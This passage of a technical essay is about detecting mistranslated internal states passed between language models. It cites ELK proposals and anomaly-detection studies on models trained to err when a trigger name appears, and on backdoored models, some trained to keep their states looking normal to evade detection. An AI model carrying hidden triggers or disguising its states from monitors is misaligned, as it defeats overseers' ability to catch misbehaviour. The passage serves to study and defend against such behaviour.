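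The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One idea was to train several reporters on different data or from different random seeds, and to select those that agree. The Center's *ELK prize results* says that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators, and that if training favours human simulators, selecting for agreement will favour them too. Even when trained separately, human simulators all imitate the same person, so they make the same mistakes, much as ridge maps with a shared penalty all delete the same coordinate. The Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked entrants to assume that simulating a person may be far simpler than translating directly and take far less computation, in which case an ensemble might contain no direct translator. Using disagreement as an alarm requires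 less than selecting for agreement, because one direct translator among many human simulators would be enough to set it off.

Another proposal was to look for sudden jumps in a translator's answers. Suppose the thief raises the fake picture in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer flips abruptly at that point, although the world has hardly changed. The Alignment Research Center objected that a predictor might store its beliefs as sentences, where inserting one "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes. A direct translator's answers would then jump too. These objections concern the worst case, and the Center says such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

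### Detectors tested on models that err on purpose

Another approach is to detect when the model has reached its answer in an unusual way, without translating the answer. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this to the example of a diamond in a vault, where the goal is to distinguish cases where the diamond stays in the vault from cases where someone tampers with the cameras. Researchers have tested the approach on models trained to make mistakes in known circumstances.

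Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models on 12 sets of questions, so that they answered correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and followed a faulty rule when "Bob" did. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They then trained a detector only on Alice's easy questions. For each new question, it collected the outputs of a probe at every layer and measured their Mahalanobis distance from the usual pattern for those easy questions. With the best probes, it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It was close to perfect on most sets, and weaker on three where the models behaved much the same for both names.

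There was a flaw in this test, because a detector could succeed by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role and tested the detectors on names they had not been trained on. They also tried many more detectors. This table shows six tasks on which both of their models learned to err. The first column of figures comes from one of Mallen and colleagues' best detectors. The others give the average over all of Johnston and colleagues' detectors, with the best single result in brackets:

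| Task | Mallen and colleagues | Johnston and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Johnston and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | not tested | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment of reviews | 1.00 | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

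Detection still worked on arithmetic, but it fell from perfect to about chance on review sentiment. For Llama, it was also close to chance on city populations.

Combining detectors may not help much, because they tend to fail together. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of a nearest-neighbour method and at 0.99 with that of a count of unfamiliar features. Detectors based on how parts of the network affect the output were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60. But an earlier post, EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, reports that such detectors did not consistently beat those that use only the states.

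A later post by the same group, EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, reports that how well Mahalanobis distance worked depended mostly on how far apart the average states for the two roles were, relative to the states' overall spread. Llama's averages were closer together than Mistral's. Llama's errors were also less pronounced, but they were still unmistakable on some of the tasks where detection failed. A model can therefore make clear, systematic errors without its states moving far. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

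Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got better results with a method that does not rely on distances between states. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts its original output for the new input and the known answers for a set of trusted examples. If the new input depends on the same mechanisms as the trusted examples, these measurements should rise and fall together, so a low correlation is a warning. On language models with backdoors, which misbehave when a hidden trigger appears in the input, the AUROC was consistently above 0.98. The method worked even on models trained to keep their states looking normal.

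Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested different models and triggers than Johnston and colleagues did, so their method might not do as well on Llama's errors about cities. It also needs the raw input and the model's weights, which is more information than the four translation checks use. Applied to the source model, it could flag inputs that the model processes strangely, but it would miss a translation error that lies entirely in the fitted map, because the source model would be working normally.

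### When novelty can be learned at all

There are also theoretical limits on detecting novelty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask when a detector can learn to recognise foreign inputs from familiar ones alone. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own distributions of familiar and foreign inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every situation, with one bound on the amount of data that holds for all of them.

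A detector cannot learn to tell familiar inputs from foreign ones in every possible situation, because the two may overlap. Learning can remain impossible even if they never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detectors built from standard, fully connected networks can learn the distinction only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their positive results need further restrictions, such as a limited number of familiar distributions that satisfy a compatibility condition. They conclude that no detector will work everywhere.

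*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the definition of learnability by letting the amount of data depend on the situation. A lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs still does not make detection learnable, because foreign regions could lie between the familiar points in any finite sample. Detection does become learnable if there is a known minimum gap between familiar and foreign inputs. The detector is then the nearest-neighbour check with that gap as its threshold. It accepts any query closer than the gap to a familiar example and flags the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and its false-alarm rate approaches zero as the familiar examples fill their region. Sufficiently smooth probability densities also make detection learnable, provided there is no overlap.

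However, the amount of data needed can be impractically large. Suppose familiar states are spread evenly over a 20-dimensional ball whose radius is five times the gap. Each anchor then covers at most 1/5²⁰ of the ball, so accepting 90% of familiar states requires at least 86 trillion anchors. There may also be no gap, as with the photographs that Guérin and colleagues brightened step by step. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case.

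All these theorems concern novelty, and even a perfect novelty detector would accept Query B and the bend at (0.5, 0, 0). Assumptions about the map itself can greatly reduce the number of anchors needed. If the true map is affine and there is no noise, 21 anchors in general position determine it everywhere in a 20-dimensional space, including far outside the support. But we can't confirm from anchors in a narrow region that the map stays affine outside it.

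## Testing a detector, setting its threshold and acting on it

Anchors from a narrow region can't confirm that a detector works outside that region. Confirming this requires running the target model on some unfamiliar inputs and checking whether the detector would have caught the bad translations.

### Holding out whole domains

The test needs anchors from several domains, such as maths problems, legal questions and film reviews:

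1. Set one domain aside.
2. Fit the map and the detector on the other domains, and choose the threshold there too.
3. Translate the source states from the domain set aside, and measure each translation error against the target model's own state.
4. Compare the errors with the detector's scores.
5. Repeat with each of the other domains set aside in turn.

A detector that learns to predict a map's errors needs one more data split, because those errors are mostly small on the domains used to fit the map. The detector should train on errors from a domain not used to fit the map, and the test should use a domain used for neither.

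Setting aside random anchors from every domain is more common, but it makes all four checks look more reliable than they are, because each test query then has close relatives among the anchors. The maps that Armstrong and colleagues fitted on one domain failed on the others, and a random split would not have revealed this. With a random split, the test includes few distant queries, so a distance check has few chances to miss one. Candidate maps rarely share a large error, and the backward map is mostly accurate. Conformal coverage is correct by design, because random splitting makes the test queries exchangeable with the calibration anchors. *Do Astronomical Foundation Models Know When They Will Fail?* reports stable results over three reshuffles of its calibration and test objects, but every reshuffle drew on the same pool, so the results may not hold for a new kind of object.

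A detector needs to be tested on more than one held-out domain. Hofmann and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a translation model's usual English sentences from a mixture of other text, then tested it on several unfamiliar kinds of text. Its AUROC was 0.96 for the Koran, 0.95 for texts about computing, 0.74 for medical texts and 0.51 for legal ones. Testing it only on computing texts would have missed that it performed close to chance on legal ones.

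### Choosing what counts as an error

Many published tests score a detector on whether it recognises texts from a different dataset. Gorbett and Jana did this with translated embeddings, using a classifier's confidence to tell the datasets apart. Such a test shows whether translation preserves the classifier's confidence, but not which translations are wrong. For example, Jha and colleagues' Stella-to-GTE translator still worked on medical records. A detector that flagged every medical record and nothing else would have a perfect AUROC against the dataset labels, but its flags would be false alarms.

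Using true errors as labels reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the test queries are ordinary and all of these translate well, while the other half are medical records and half of those translate badly. A detector that only recognises medical records has an AUROC of 0.83 against the true errors, although it can't distinguish a good translation of a record from a bad one. Calculating the AUROC within the held-out domain, here the medical records, reveals this because the result is 0.5, no better than chance.

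The error measure should also suit the intended use. *CacheLink* (2026) fitted ridge maps between the caches of two Qwen models, which are the intermediate results a language model stores while reading. On longer texts, the translated caches became less useful for the task even though their reconstruction error fell. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) instead measured how much the target model's next-word probabilities changed when a translated cache replaced its own. They also tested whether the model could recall a specific detail from a long text, and report one experiment in which measuring the probabilities alone would have missed a failure.

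*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) provides a useful control by comparing passing the right state with passing nothing or a state from a different example. If the wrong state helps just as much, the benefit doesn't come from the translated content.

### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows what a detector would achieve at each possible threshold. Coverage is the share of queries that the detector accepts. Risk is the share of those accepted queries whose translation error exceeds the tolerance:

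coverage = accepted queries / all queries

risk = badly translated accepted queries / accepted queries

For the small example, suppose there are 1,000 queries. Of these, 900 are ordinary ones spread evenly over the disc of radius 1 in the anchors' plane, 50 are copies of (3, 0, 0), 30 are copies of Query A and 20 are copies of Query B. With the original ridge map and a tolerance of 0.25, only the copies of Queries A and B count as errors. Leverage then gives this curve:

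| Highest leverage accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.119 | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.476 | 92.0% | 2.2% |
| 4.29 | 97.0% | 2.1% |
| No limit | 100% | 5.0% |

The strictest threshold here raises the risk instead of lowering it, because it rejects three quarters of the ordinary queries and keeps every copy of Query B. The AUROC of 0.69 does not show this increase.

AUROC can also make two detectors look more alike than they are. *ACTMAP* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) trained a detector to recognise a language model's wrong answers from its internal states. On trivia questions, half of which Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the detector's AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.85 for a simpler score based on how uncertain the model was about each word. But if at most 5% of accepted answers could be wrong, the trained detector could accept 18.3% of the answers and the simpler score only 6.2%.

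### When bad translations are rare

Suppose 1% of queries translate badly, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good translations. Out of 10,000 queries, it flags 90 of the 100 bad ones and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 90 of its 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

The detector may still be worth using. Only 10 of the 9,415 queries it accepts have bad translations, so it reduces the risk from 1% to 0.1%. It raises 6.5 flags for every bad translation it catches, so acting on the flags is worthwhile if a bad translation does more than 6.5 times as much harm as responding to a flag. For half its flags to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9%.

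The same detector's flags are much more reliable if 20% of queries translate badly. In that case 82% of them are correct, assuming the false-alarm rate stays at 5%. That rate would probably rise on an unfamiliar domain, because good translations would look unusual too.

A detector's probabilities need correcting for the same reason. If half its training cases were bad, a 90% probability of a bad translation means odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of translations are bad in use, the odds are 99 times smaller, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 8%. Dardini and Calegari saw the effect of omitting this correction when they resampled their balanced test sets to match how often the models were normally right. Where the models were right only 7% to 23% of the time, the average gap between the detector's confidence and the actual accuracy grew to 15–24 percentage points. Making all the probabilities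 more or less extreme by a single factor did not fix this.

Rare errors also make a detector hard to test. If 1% of translations are bad, a random sample of 1,000 queries would include only about ten bad translations. If the detector caught nine of those ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

### Combining detectors

Suppose we want to use leverage, ensemble spread, round-trip error and the adaptive conformal radius together, with false alarms on at most 5% of ordinary queries. The simplest way is to turn each score into a conformal p-value and flag a query if any of the four p-values is 1.25% or less. This keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however the scores are related. Each score needs at least 79 calibration states, because with fewer its p-value can't be that small.

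This combination catches fewer bad translations when the checks' scores are correlated. Four independent checks would have a total false-alarm rate of 4.9%, almost the full 5% allowance. Four checks that always ranked queries identically would have a total rate of 1.25%, so they would act as one check with a needlessly strict threshold. If each check catches 60% of bad translations at that threshold, four independent checks catch 97% between them, but four identical ones still catch 60%. A single one of those identical checks, given the full 5% allowance, would catch at least as many as all four.

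For linear maps, the Bayesian spread, the adaptive radius in the small example and the ridge round-trip error mostly repeat what leverage measures. To use the full 5% false-alarm allowance even when the scores are correlated, one can take the smallest of the four p-values as a new score and calibrate it on a fresh set of ordinary states. This adds no information beyond what the four scores contain.

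It is better to combine checks that respond to different faults. For example, leverage can be paired with disagreement among curved maps, or a distance check on the source state with one on the translated state, though neither pair helps with Query B.

Evidence from other tasks also supports mixing different kinds of score:

- Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split an image classifier's states into a part that strongly affects its output and a part that hardly does. The second part was better for detecting very unfamiliar images, and the first for detecting slightly unfamiliar ones. Using both worked best.
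- *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) compared a judge with a monitor that tracks an agent's steps. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted context. The monitor caught all the corrupted cases and did badly on drift.
- In the galaxy study, objects that the error predictor wrongly marked as difficult differed in nearest-neighbour distance from those it rightly marked. Adding that distance might therefore remove some false alarms.

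### A new model needs a new test

A detector that works for one model may be useless for another. Dardini and Calegari trained their detector in one setting and tested it unchanged in others:

| What changed between training and test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The dataset (one set of factual questions to another) | 0.837 |
| The task (factual questions to maths) | 0.617 |
| The task (factual questions to summaries) | 0.512 |
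| The model generating the answers | 0.510 |
| The model's size (Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B) | 0.520 |

A detector trained on the larger Qwen model's own states averaged 0.868, so that model was not harder to monitor. The detector failed to transfer between models because it reads averages of particular blocks of coordinates, and the same block can represent something quite different in another model.

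A score that doesn't depend on particular coordinates might carry over better, but its threshold would still need recalibrating. When the monitor in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* was calibrated on Qwen2.5-7B and used on an agent running Llama 3.1 8B, it had an AUROC of 0.527 and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

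*HalluWord* (2026) describes another way to reuse a detector, by fitting a ridge map from the new model's states to those of the model the detector was trained on. This is somewhat circular for detecting bad translations, since the detector would depend on a second map that could fail on the same unusual queries.

Changing a model also breaks the translation map. In *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sending model but kept the interface trained for the old one. One receiving model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 12% to 0.7%, close to the 0.5% it scored with no message. Software can catch this failure without a statistical detector by checking whether either model has changed since the map was fitted.

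### What to do with a flagged query

There are four main responses to a flag:

| Response | Cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Almost no computation, but the user gets no result | Unsuitable if every query needs an answer |
| Send text in place of the state | The source model writes a message and the target model reads it | The message may omit what the target needs |
| Run the target model on the original input | A full reading of the input | The input must still be available |
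| Collect anchors near the query and refit | Both models process new inputs, and the map and threshold need updating | Too slow for a single urgent query |

Of these options, only running the target model gives the true target state by definition, so it corrects even errors like Query B's, if something flags them. The time it takes depends on the length of the input. In one test by Kvedaras and Rasymas, a model took 6,823 milliseconds to begin answering when it reprocessed 32,000 tokens, and 208 milliseconds with a translated cache. Translation saves less time for shorter inputs and smaller models. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) reports 34.5 milliseconds for translation and 158.7 milliseconds for processing the input, at 8,000 to 16,000 tokens.

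Because translation is so much faster than re-reading, it can be worth tolerating many false alarms. With the detector that flags 585 queries in 10,000, translating everything and re-reading only the flagged inputs takes an average of 208 + 0.0585 × 6,823 = 607 milliseconds per query, about an eleventh of the time for re-reading everything. Even flagging half the queries would save nearly half the time.

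These timings assume that the source model has already read the input for another purpose. *BridgeKV* (2026) points out that a measurement starting after that reading leaves out part of the time a fresh request takes.

Text is slower to send than internal states. *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that run on the same model to communicate either in text alone or in a mixture of text and internal vectors. Text alone took 505 tokens and 5.5 seconds per question, compared with 72 tokens and 1.5 seconds for the mixture. Accuracy was about the same (58.4% and 57.8%), so falling back on text need not make the answers worse.

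Text preserves exact names and numbers particularly well. *XBridge* (2026) found that passing only continuous vectors can preserve the general context but lose the identity of rare words, so it sends exact names through a separate channel. In one direction between two Kimi models, Kvedaras and Rasymas raised recall of a specific detail from 9% to 99% by giving the map each token's identity. But a summary written by the source model can't restore a feature that the source model never detected.

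New anchors help most when many similar queries are likely to follow. In the small example, adding Query A and its true target to the four anchors reduces Query A's error from 2.00 to 0.05. Doing the same with Query B reduces Query B's error only to 1.79, and raises the error of the ordinary query with the same source state from 0.02 to 0.21.

Each time the target model re-reads a flagged query, it produces a new anchor pair and shows whether the flag was right. These pairs come only from flagged queries, so one should also run the target model on a random sample of accepted queries. If 1,000 such checks find no bad translations, probably fewer than 0.3% of accepted queries have one.

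### Fallbacks in current systems

Current systems for passing states between models have parts of such a fallback. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of 18 works on passing internal states between agents, recommends supporting a text-only fallback and rejecting malformed or missing states before they affect later output. This check would miss a confident mistranslation, which is neither malformed nor missing. The survey also calls for tests on unseen model pairs and tasks.

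*Unified AI Gateway* (2026), a design for directing requests to different models, requires routing rules that respond when a map falls below a quality threshold or when sending a cache becomes slower than re-reading the input. RaReCache builds in a partial re-read. According to Kvedaras and Rasymas, a small model reads the text, and a large one recomputes the 30% to 40% of positions where the two models' rankings disagree.

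*The Bicameral Model* (2026) describes a learned gate that controls how much of a translated signal enters the receiving model. When the gate is at zero, the receiving model continues as if it had received nothing. However, the gate's value depends on the receiving model's own state, so a good and a bad translation arriving at the same moment would get the same value.

Passing uncertainty along with a state is still mostly a proposal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agents pass on their decisions without the uncertainty behind those decisions, and suggest attaching a representation of it taken from the model's internal states. In a small test with one Qwen model, internal states were a better predictor of whether the model was uncertain than its answer, a numerical score or a written statement.

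This is uncertainty about the source model's decision, and a confident decision can still translate badly. The translation could also lose this uncertainty if it lies along a direction that the anchors don't cover. Sending the detector's p-value separately, as an ordinary number, would be safer. No published system seems to send such a warning with each translated state and fall back when the warning is high.

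### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared all four checks on the same translation task. The galaxy study comes closest. It compares predicted difficulty with true translation error and examines nearest-neighbour distance, but it does not test ensembles or round trips, or hold out a domain.

The nine domains that Armstrong and colleagues used would suit such an experiment. For each pair of models, one could fit the maps on seven domains, train the error predictor on an eighth and test everything on the ninth, which gives 72 possible assignments. The detectors should include leverage, the spread of both resampled linear maps and curved maps, round-trip error with a separately fitted backward map, and an adaptive conformal radius. A baseline that uses only a query's domain would show how much of each detector's performance comes from recognising the subject.

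The experiment should record both the translation error and the change in the target model's output. It could also include errors that are undetectable by construction, for example by removing a feature from the source states before fitting and testing while leaving it in the target states. The main comparison would be the risk at equal coverage within each held-out domain, for each detector alone and combined with leverage. If the combinations did no better than leverage alone, the extra maps and round trips would not be worth computing.
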